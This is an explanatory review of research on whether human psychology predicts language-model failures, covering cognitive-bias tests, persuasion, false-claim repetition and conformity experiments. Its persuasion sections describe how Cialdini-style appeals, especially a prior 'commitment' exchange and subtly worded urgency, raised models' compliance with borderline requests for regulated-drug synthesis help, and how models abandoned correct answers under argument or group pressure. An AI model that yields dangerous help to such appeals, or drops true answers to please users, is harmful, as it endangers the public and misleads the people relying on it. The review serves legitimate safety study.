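# Do models of human psychology predict the failures of language models?

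## What it would mean for psychology to predict a model's failures

Language models are computer systems that learn to predict text and then receive further training to act as assistants. Some of their failures resemble human ones. A model may give dangerous help after a persuasive request, drop a correct answer because a user disagrees, or choose differently when someone rewords a question. Psychologists know a good deal about the same lapses in people, including who complies with whom, when a group pulls its members towards a wrong answer, and how wording and irrelevant numbers affect people's judgement. Since 2022, researchers have been running psychological experiments on language models. One hope is that, if human findings carry over, developers could use them to predict a model's failures before anyone has seen them.

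Whether they carry over depends on how models come to behave as they do, and on how strictly one reads the word "predict".

### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they show a neural network (layers of simple connected units) an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the connections to make similar errors less likely. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may well add more questions, as in an exam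 paper, instead of answering.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), distinguishes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, people typically rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the assistant earns reward for answers that the second model scores highly. In the third method, a program checks the answers by running code against a test or comparing the final number with the known solution, and the assistant earns reward for correct answers whether or not anyone likes them.

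Training on such checkable tasks matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this training as the dominant way to post-train them. A conversational model answers directly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained how each line fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee beans. The written steps help because the model rereads its own text as it writes, so the text can serve as a scratchpad.

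### What counts as a failure

The experiments mostly concern three kinds of failure. One is giving help that the model should refuse. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, for example, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked for instructions for making a regulated drug. Researchers measure this failure by the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model does what the user asked. Meincke and colleagues call the susceptibility they found "parahuman", meaning it resembles a human response in a system that is not human.

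Another is abandoning a right answer when somebody objects or a group disagrees. The last is letting an irrelevant detail change a decision. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that when Oh and Demberg changed the labels on a pair of moral options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' moral preferences reversed.

When a model answers wrongly because it never learned a fact, the error has little to do with pressure or judgement, so the psychology of either would not predict it.

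### Why human findings might carry over, and why they might not

One reason to expect human-like failures is that people wrote most of the training text, which records their concessions and mistakes along with their knowledge. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides some experimental support. When researchers fine-tuned base models on different sets of instructions, each model largely kept the cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement) from its own pretraining. Human ratings can also lead to such failures, because raters reward the answers they prefer. Lin points out that this can train a model to agree with any statement it is given, including both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

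Much of psychology, however, is about creatures with bodies, reputations and poor memories. Experiments on movement or pupil dilation have no direct counterpart in a system that only reads and writes. Social experiments are easy to convert into text, but the text may leave out what caused the behavior in people. Lin gives the example of the prompt "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" A person who reads it in company may worry about status or belonging. In a model, the prompt may simply make agreement more probable. These two mechanisms can produce the same answers in one experiment and different answers in another, for instance when people answer in private and worry less about what others think.

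People and models also differ in memory. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. People often tried ingredients in the order shown on the screen, so they didn't have to remember every failed recipe. A model doesn't need this strategy because its whole history of attempts is in the prompt, although Molinaro and colleagues allow that it could have picked up similar habits from human data. Overall, people explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly.

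Training on tasks whose answers a program can check is another reason to doubt that human psychology predicts a model's failures. When a human bias leads to wrong answers on these tasks, the training discourages the bias, however common it was in the pretraining text.

### How the approach began

The work took shape in 2022. In February, Jones and Steinhardt's *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) used findings about people to guess how models would go wrong, chiefly models that write code. A few months later, Binz and Schulz released *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), about what was then OpenAI's leading language model. PNAS published the study in 2023, and many later studies cite it.

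Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve classic vignettes, short stories that end in a question. One describes an outspoken, politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. It answered six of the twelve correctly, and its other six answers were all errors that people commonly make.

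Then Binz and Schulz altered the stories slightly, and GPT-3's answers stopped resembling people's. In a puzzle about a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, they asked how probable it was that the cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%. It solved a logic puzzle about four cards but got it wrong when they listed the cards in a different order. They also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles, and it showed three of six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had identified in human choices.

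The next result complicated this, because the resemblance could come and go between generations of models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it is tempting to say that the cave was half full after 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 500 people for comparison.

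The smallest models gave the tempting answer in under 5% of cases, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The share rose to 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% in the largest versions, well above the 55% for humans. It then dropped to 15% in ChatGPT-3.5 and to zero in ChatGPT-4. Size alone probably does not explain the drop, since ChatGPT-3.5 was likely about as large as the GPT-3 version it came from. Hagendorff and colleagues speculate that the cause was improved training on human feedback or exposure to many similar puzzles. Written reasoning also played some part, since ChatGPT-4 gave the tempting answer in 10% of cases when told to answer as briefly as possible without explanation.

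In *Machine Psychology*, the paper that gave the field its name, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose treating models as participants in behavioural experiments and studying the relation between prompts and answers, without looking inside the network. They expect the method to yield predictions, including of "specific failure modes". They also call for hypotheses that state which behaviour to expect if the model has some property and which to expect if it lacks it, and for controls that exclude other explanations.

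In their 2024 revision, they reported that many human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 30 biases in 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. These findings are compatible, because a bias can appear in some of the 20 models and be absent from the rest. Even for a single model, the result can depend on the test procedure. Jones and Steinhardt found that GPT-3 tended to shift its estimates towards a number mentioned beforehand, which psychologists call anchoring, though many of its answers were gibberish. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no anchoring in GPT-3.

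### Four tests

Predicting a model's failures therefore takes more than finding a human effect in the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose that clerks must reject incomplete application forms, and that psychologists have found them more lenient when the applicant mentions a deadline. Researchers give the same forms to a language model and compare the results with a matched control, which is a prompt that differs from the test prompt only in the feature being tested. Here, the control replaces the sentence about the deadline with one of equal length that doesn't mention a deadline.

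| What the form adds (invented figures) | People who approve | Model's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline (matched control) | 20% | 20% |
| Deadline within the hour | 30% | 75% |
| Deadline in a month | 22% | 74% |
| Deadline within the hour, and a warning that an auditor will check the decision | 21% | 75% |

The model passes the test of presence because the deadline changes its approval rate by more than chance would. It also passes the test of direction, since both people and the model become more lenient. It fails the third test, size, because the deadline adds 10 percentage points to the approval rate in people and 55 in the model. It also fails the fourth, which concerns moderators, the conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect. A distant deadline or the prospect of an audit almost removes the effect in people but makes no real difference to the model, which seems to react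 to any mention of a deadline, whether or not there is any pressure.

These last two tests determine how useful the human finding is. It would correctly lead a tester to try deadlines on the model. But the tester would expect a modest failure instead of a collapse, would treat distant deadlines as harmless, and might recommend the audit warning as a safeguard.

Presence is also the easiest test to pass by accident. Lin warns against counting a thousand answers from one model as a thousand independent participants, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. A result may also not hold for later models. On puzzles of the bat-colony type, the largest GPT-3 models made the same kind of error as people, and made it more often, but models two product generations later made almost no errors.

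### Predicting a result and naming it afterwards

All four tests can be applied to existing data, but a prediction has to be made before the results are known. Jones and Steinhardt based theirs on attribute substitution, the human habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. They reasoned that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might likewise simplify a demanding condition, so they asked it for programs that delete only those files which use *all* of several named software packages. With one or two packages, Codex wrote correct code for 90% of the prompts. With three or more, it wrote code that deleted the wrong files at least 80% of the time, often by checking for only one of the packages. The human finding had given them reason to look for this kind of error and to expect it to get worse with difficulty.

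Jones and Steinhardt also made a correct prediction that drew more loosely on human psychology. The framing effect is a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. From it they took the more general idea that irrelevant text might mislead a code model, and they placed an unrelated, unfinished function before each task. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and in 91.7% of cases it copied the line that marked the function as unfinished. People who fall for a framing effect don't copy irrelevant text in this way. Jones and Steinhardt mention a simpler explanation, that in the public code Codex learned from, one unfinished function may often follow another. Psychology suggested a useful test, but the training data better explains the result. They add that models may also err in ways that no known system does, in which case a catalogue of human errors would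 not help researchers guess what those failures are.

Naming a failure afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, an observer can call it conformity, and if it sticks to a wrong one, the observer can call it belief perseverance. Because a label is available for either outcome, applying one afterwards doesn't show that psychology predicted the failure. To make a real prediction, researchers have to specify the prompt, the direction of the effect and preferably the moderators before the model answers, and count the attempts that fail. Lin notes that researchers can easily try dozens of wordings on a model and report only the one that worked.

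Even a forecast made in advance can succeed for the wrong reason. If a model's training text includes an experiment and its known results, which is called contamination, the model may reproduce the published result from memory. Its agreement with human participants is then poor evidence of how it will behave in a situation nobody has written about. Binz and Schulz raised this doubt about their own vignettes, many of which come from famous experiments. The same doubt is why the bat colony replaced the lily pads of the original puzzle.

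## Persuasion: refused requests and false claims

Psychologists have a widely used list of appeals that make people more likely to agree to requests, and researchers can put nearly all of them in a written message. If the list also applies to language models, a model should comply more often with a request it usually refuses when the request includes one of these appeals. Researchers also test whether a model will abandon a correct answer when they argue against it, or come to accept a false statement when they repeat it.

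### Cialdini's seven principles

The list comes from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University and the author of *Influence: The Psychology of Persuasion*. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, a preliminary study that Cialdini co-wrote, summarise the evidence on people:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials. In a 1966 experiment, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a physician.
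- Commitment: people who have publicly taken a position try to act consistently with it, so agreeing to a small request makes them likelier to agree to a larger one.
- Liking: people prefer to help those they like, and compliments raise compliance in laboratory bargaining and in sales.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours, and even small gifts sharply increase agreement with later requests.
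- Scarcity: people value what is running out, and deadlines or limited quantities make them more inclined to buy.
- Social proof: people judge what is appropriate by what comparable others do, so statistics and testimonials help to persuade them.
- Unity: a shared identity, such as family, nationality or party, makes people more partial and more compliant.

This research lets us predict the direction of each principle's effect, but not its size. It covers shoppers, nurses and negotiators, and we can't work out from a gift's effect on a restaurant customer how many percentage points a favour should add to a model's compliance with a request for help with dangerous chemistry.

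Meincke and colleagues stated their expectations in advance and based them on patterns in training text. For example, titles and credentials often appear shortly before words of acceptance or instruction, so mentioning an expert might make a model more likely to comply. They made a similar argument for each of the other six principles, and none of the arguments requires a model to feel obliged or flattered.

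### Experiments with refused requests

The preliminary study tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small conversational model from OpenAI, would insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug when asked. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of principle, request and prompt type, 28,000 in all, and had another model judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied. On average, it complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive prompts. In 70,000 conversations about other insults and drugs, the persuasive prompts raised compliance by less, an average of 28 percentage points.

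In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the model always complied with the control in 12 of 49 combinations of principle and request, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In another 10, it never complied under either condition. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

Meincke and colleagues dealt with this in their main study, which PNAS published in May 2026. They tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, using only requests for help making regulated drugs. They took substances from US federal lists, grouped them by type, and tried every candidate in a pilot. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, considering only those for which the models sometimes helped and sometimes refused, so that persuasion could either raise or lower compliance. The control rate therefore applies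 to borderline requests chosen for the experiment, and doesn't show how often these models help with drug-making in general.

The study ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt, for a total of 126,000. Because the newer models often hedged, a judging model rated each reply on three levels instead of yes or no: a refusal, partial help that withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, or full help. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human check covered 70 conversations and that the headline rates count help "in some capacity". Those rates therefore don't show how often persuasion turned a refusal into complete instructions.

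Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three reasoning models, drugs | Lift in the reasoning models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% | 7 |
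| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% | 22 |
| All seven | 28% → 67% | 39% → 77% | 35% → 51% | 16 |

### How strong the effect is

Odds, the chance that the model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't, make the two studies easier to compare. In the preliminary study, persuasion moved them from 0.333/0.667, or about 0.5, to 0.720/0.280, or about 2.6. It multiplied the odds by a little more than five. In the main study, they went from about 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of 1.9. (Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, wrote that persuasion more than doubled the odds, which slightly overstates the pooled result.)

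Reasoning may explain the decline, but the studies also differ in their models, prompts, substances and rating scales. Every model in the main study had reasoning switched on, so there is no version without it for comparison. Meincke and colleagues suggest two explanations, that the earlier model was smaller and that one of the earlier requests, the insult, was easier. The second fits their own figures poorly, because GPT-4o mini complied with the control prompts less often for the insult than for the drug, and persuasion raised compliance by almost the same amount for both, 39 percentage points for the insult and 38 for the drug.

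The average also depends heavily on one principle, commitment. The seven lifts in the main study add up to 110 points, and commitment accounts for 36 of them. The other six average roughly 12 points. In the preliminary study too, commitment brought compliance to 100% for both requests. It was also the most reliable principle when the researchers tried further insults and drugs, while the ranking of the other six kept changing.

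### Is the susceptibility "parahuman"?

Meincke and colleagues call this susceptibility "parahuman", but say only that models act "as if" they were human. Their evidence is good on the first two tests, presence and direction. They compared persuasion with a control for each of seven principles in each of three models, and all 21 comparisons showed a rise, 19 of them statistically significant. The comparisons aren't independent, because all three models received versions of the same seven pairs of prompts. But even if we count only the seven pairs, the evidence is good. If the appeals made no difference, each pair would be as likely to show a fall as a rise, and the chance of seven rises would be 1 in 128.

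How the researchers arrived at their prompts matters more. Two of them, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they "rebel against it" and compliance falls sharply. For these models, the researchers had to make the appeals subtler, for instance by mentioning a time limit only in passing. So some ways of expressing the same principles lower compliance. The 21 rises show what a persuader can achieve after adjusting the message, and a tester who used the first flattering sentence they thought of might have seen compliance fall.

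Meincke and colleagues regard this resistance as another human trait, since people also become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic. If they are right, it would count towards the fourth test, on moderators. During testing, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. But these observations were incidental, and testing the explanation would take an experiment that varies how obvious the same appeal is and measures the effect on people and models.

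Wording also affects compliance when the prompt contains no persuasion. In the preliminary study, compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% for the drug request and from 2% to 90% for the insult. Nothing in Cialdini's list predicts such a wide range. For example, one control for social proof mentioned that only 8% of other language models had agreed to insult the user, which ought to discourage anyone who follows the crowd. GPT-4o mini complied in 90% of those conversations, compared with 19% when the user simply asked. Changing the 8% to 92% raised compliance by only 5 percentage points. Most of the increase over the simple request therefore came from something else in the message, perhaps the remark that the user didn't mind.

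Each persuasive prompt still differs from its own control mainly in the appeal, so the increases are real for those prompts, but their size depends as much on the exact wording as on the principle. Meincke and colleagues make the same point when they warn against using their rates to rank the principles. In the main study, the control rates were less extreme but still ranged from 19% to 57%.

Commitment is the strongest principle, but it has the weakest control. In the persuasive version, the model first answers an easier, related request and then receives the one it should refuse. In the control, it receives only the second request. The persuasive version therefore includes an extra exchange, with a detailed answer of the kind the user wants next. People in such experiments supposedly comply because they want to be consistent, but a language model may comply because it continues text and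 the earlier answer provides a precedent. The code-writing model Codex similarly copied part of the unfinished function that Jones and Steinhardt had placed before its task.

The two explanations would predict different results if the earlier answer were presented in the conversation as somebody else's. A person who has only read another person's answer has made no commitment, so the human effect should shrink. The answer would still set a precedent, so an effect based on precedent should remain. The comparison in the main study can't separate the two explanations, which matters for commitment because a third of the total lift depends on it.

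Some other prompts in the main study raise a different doubt because they cast the model as a character in a short scene. In one case reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger in the scene made the request and 66% when the character's sister did. The model could have been writing what a person in that position would plausibly say, without being susceptible to the appeal itself, though the user gets the dangerous answer either way. Role-play can't be the whole explanation, because the preliminary prompts for authority and unity addressed GPT-4o mini directly and also raised compliance.

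The third test, size, requires a human comparison, and neither study put the same requests to a group of people. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. By that rough standard, GPT-4o mini failed the test. The 16-point effect in the main study may be closer to human effects.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a survey of people makes a model more likely to comply, while a survey of AI systems "has no effect". In humans, social proof works best when it describes the behaviour of similar people. If models applied this rule to themselves, the survey of AI systems should have the stronger effect. The result makes more sense if models learned from human writing that "most people do this" tends to precede agreement. It is slightly at odds with the preliminary study, where the statistic about other language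 models did have an effect, though a small one for the insult.

Meincke and colleagues also attribute their findings as a whole to training on human text and on ratings that reward polite, cooperative answers. They point out that models from three companies with different approaches to safety had the same weakness, and that reasoning before answering didn't remove it. A quirk of one company's training is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But this evidence doesn't favour their explanation of commitment over the simpler one, because all three models continue text and any of them could follow a precedent.

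### Arguing against a correct answer

Experiments on factual questions allow a stricter comparison with human findings because some deliberately vary a moderator. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hateful language. GPT-4o then wrote up to four messages in favour of the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, claims to credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again outside the conversation, because a model may reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer, or accept the argument and keep its answer. Robustness is 100% minus the share of questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth message.

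Robustness averaged 71.7% for GPT-4o mini, the best of the six models, and 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest. Most of the smallest model's changes came after the first message. Some may reflect weak knowledge, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o answered with high confidence, and a much smaller model could have been unsure of many of them. Larger models weren't always more robust. Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 32.5% with 72 billion. Huang and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more than size.

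The study also gave the arguments features that human research links to persuasion, such as a source with authority, a source from the model's own group, or politer language. As expected, authority lowered robustness on all three sets of questions for four of the six models. It made almost no difference to Llama 3.2-3B, whose robustness was already low. It had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B, whose robustness rose from 8.9% to 27.4% on general knowledge and from 45.5% to 75.4% on hateful language when the arguments came from a supervisor.

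A source from the model's own group was more persuasive on all three question sets for three of the six models. Human psychology was an even worse guide to the effect of politeness. Huang and colleagues cite research in which politeness reduces people's resistance to persuasion, but politer messages were less persuasive than the originals in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

Huang and colleagues cite studies in which authority backfired with people too, so one could also describe Mistral 7B's behaviour as human-like after the fact. But a tester could not have predicted from research on people that authority would backfire with Mistral 7B and have its usual effect on the two Qwen models.

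Confidence is the clearest test of a moderator. People who repeatedly express an attitude tend to become harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues expected a similar benefit when they asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. Average robustness instead fell in 12 of 18 combinations. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points on average, and the larger Qwen model became less robust under every condition. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B often improved, so the effect isn't simply the reverse of the human one.

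Giving a confidence rating with an answer is not quite the same as repeatedly expressing an attitude, which may explain part of the difference. Among answers that eventually changed, stated confidence averaged 4.2 at first and fell with each message until the switch. A model's stated confidence can therefore help predict when it will change its answer, even though asking for a rating usually makes a change more likely.

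Directly instructing models to keep their correct answers despite persuasive arguments had equally uneven effects. On a smaller test sample, the instruction raised GPT-4o mini's robustness from 60.1% to 95.0%, but raised the smaller Qwen model's only from 39.2% to 41.8%.

### Repeating a false statement

Repetition is an even simpler form of persuasion, because it adds no argument. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, most of them altered versions of well-known facts, and gave each one to seven models 50 times in a row within a single conversation. Human annotators marked whether each reply affirmed the false statement, without knowing which model had written it.

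Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the statement in four of its 5,000 replies (0.08%), and GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In most conversations it rejected the statement every time, but in some it rejected the statement at first and later alternated between agreeing and disagreeing. Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

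The obvious human comparison is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. In the original 1977 experiment, students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and rated the repeated statements as truer, whether they were true or false. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process and take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

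GPT-3.5 differs in some ways from the people in these experiments. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Illusory truth effect* reports that people's belief in a statement rises most the second time they encounter it and only slightly after that, even in a study with up to 27 repetitions. *Repeating aids believing*, by Schwarz, Jiang and colleagues, reports that a single repetition made climate misinformation seem truer, even to people who support climate science. GPT-3.5 still rejected most of the statements after 50 repetitions, and when it did accept one, it often changed its answer back.

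Knowledge seems to protect models more clearly than it protects people. In people, the illusory truth effect can occur even when a statement contradicts what they already know. In the Arizona experiment, obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models were about 40% more likely to affirm an obscure falsehood than a familiar one. In *Study*, the university's announcement, Kelley reports that all seven models were weaker on obscure topics and suggests that more training data on a subject makes a model more resistant to false claims about it.

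People and models also differ in memory. People's higher ratings lasted for weeks. When Rodriguez and colleagues showed the seven models their own false replies in new conversations, four corrected every one, so any effect of repetition on those four ended with the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, so they may have come from a mistaken fact unrelated to repetition.

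The comparison is also imperfect, because participants in an illusory truth experiment only read and rate statements, while a user who makes the same false claim 50 times is pressing the model to agree. The model could yield because of sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. The GPT-3.5 experiment had no condition in which the statement appeared repeatedly without a user asserting it. It also did not introduce a new falsehood late in the conversation, which would have shown whether GPT-3.5 simply becomes less reliable in longer conversations.

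In a follow-up with 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest affirmation rate, 22.2%, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). But many of its replies were sarcastic, and annotators agreed less about them than about any other model's, so some of the replies counted as affirmations may have been mockery.

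Another team has found models accepting claims that they had previously called false. In Stuff (2026), the researchers describe models changing their position when a user nudged them. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* compares such failures to the way people come to accept misinformation through repetition, social pressure and conversational cues. A model that gives in to an insistent user could be showing any of these three human mechanisms, or none of them.

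In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) separated repetition from insistence. They asked four models to act as social media users and showed each five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed. In the same conversation, the model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The new statements are the control that the Arizona experiment lacked, because the model rated them after an equally long conversation. The 100 statements weren't available online, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training.

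Each model rated truth in some runs and importance, sentiment or interest in others. This matters because of another human finding, the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes people rate things more favourably in general. If repetition raises every kind of rating, it has no special connection with truth. To describe the change, the researchers fitted the equation

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

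Here r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average rating when repeated. The offset is the change in rating for a statement that scores 4, the midpoint, when new. The tilt measures how the change varies with the original rating. With an invented offset of 0.5 and tilt of −0.2, repetition would raise a doubtful statement from 2 to 2.9 and a plausible one from 6 to 6.1.

Repetition affected each of the four models differently. Gemma-3-4b showed an illusory truth effect, since repetition raised its ratings of truth specifically. In Qwen2.5-7B, repetition raised all four kinds of rating, as the mere exposure effect predicts. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower on other qualities, which fits neither effect. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and its responses were mildly sceptical of repeated content. In the three models whose truth ratings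 changed, repetition raised those ratings most for the statements that the models had initially rated least true.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four small models. Three showed some increase in truth ratings, but only one showed the full human pattern, a rise in truth ratings alone. Ratings also depended strongly on the statement and on which other posts were in the feed. A tester might have expected the effect in language models generally, because an earlier study by Griffin and colleagues had found the human pattern in one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

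## Conformity to a wrong majority

In the experiments on argument and repetition, a single user usually did the persuading. In a conformity experiment, several others give the same wrong answer, without arguing or insisting, and the researchers see whether the participant gives it too. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1950s and know several conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect, so conformity is a demanding case for the fourth test, on moderators.

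### Asch's line experiment

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the social psychologist Solomon Asch described experiments he had begun at Swarthmore College in 1951. In the first version, eight male students looked at a line on a card and took turns saying aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Seven of them were actors, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line before the only real participant answered.

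The task was easy, and students who answered alone made mistakes on fewer than 1% of trials. With the actors present, participants gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time (later papers often quote 32%). According to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*, 76% of participants conformed at least once.

Asch then varied the conditions. A single opponent had little effect, two or three had much more, and conformity levelled off at a majority of three or four. One ally, an actor who gave the right answer, cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Participants also conformed less when they wrote their answers down privately. They conformed more when the lines were close in length, but some still followed the group when the line it chose was seven inches off.

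Conformity also depends on who is in the majority. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, repeated the experiment with actors who seemed to belong either to the participant's own group (the in-group) or to another (the out-group). Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching handout, describes the groups as psychology students and ancient history students. When participants answered in public, they conformed on 58% of trials with an in-group majority and on 8% with an out-group majority. Comparing these figures with each other is safer than comparing them with 32%, as writers usually do, because both come from the same experiment, while the handout attributes the 32% to Asch.

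In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may follow others because the others may know better (informational influence), which explains why they conform more on hard questions. They may also follow others to fit in or avoid disapproval, even if they privately disagree (normative influence), which explains why they conform less in private. The two can also work together. Abrams and colleagues found that in-group actors made participants less sure of their own judgement than out-group actors did, so group membership affected what people took as evidence.

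Informational influence is more plausible in language models than normative influence, because a model has no friendships to protect. If models learned from text that several people who agree are often right, a unanimous group should affect their answers most when the question is hard.

### Seven wrong answers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's design for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn with rows of equals signs. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a new conversation, and this time the prompt listed the answers of seven earlier participants, who had all chosen the same wrong option. They defined conformity as follows:

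conformity rate = (answers that match the group's wrong option) ÷ (questions the model had answered correctly alone)

When the prompt didn't mention groups, the models conformed on an average of 13.3% of questions, less than half the 32% rate Asch found in people. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed on 40.8%, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the average would be about 10.8%.

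Like people, each model tended to conform most on hard tasks, meaning those on which the other models did worst. In 14 of the 108 combinations of model and task, conformity exceeded 32%, and in half of those the model had answered fewer than 48.5% of the questions correctly when alone. Some of this conformity may not involve giving up knowledge, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the procedure counts those questions as ones the model can solve.

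The line task has the same problem. It is trivial for people, but the models with up to 4 billion parameters got only 48% of the lines right when they answered alone, compared with 96% for models with at least 27 billion. Five of the 12 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more often than Asch's participants on this task. The rows of equals signs were a hard question for these five, so we can infer little from their conformity about what happens when the right answer is obvious.

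### In-groups and out-groups

Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the seven participants by group. One of the three groupings was arbitrary, with the model assigned to Group Blue and others to Group Green. The other two used real categories, one separating AI assistants from humans and the other separating the model's own family from OpenAI's GPT models.

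| Groups named in the prompt | Conformity to an in-group majority | Conformity to an out-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| No groups | 13.3% | 13.3% |

On average, the effect on both sides is in the same direction as in people. Two of the individual changes, the rise for the model's own family and the fall for a human majority, were not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take human input seriously may keep models from discounting human answers in the usual way. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that unlabeled participants were human, in which case the label added no information.

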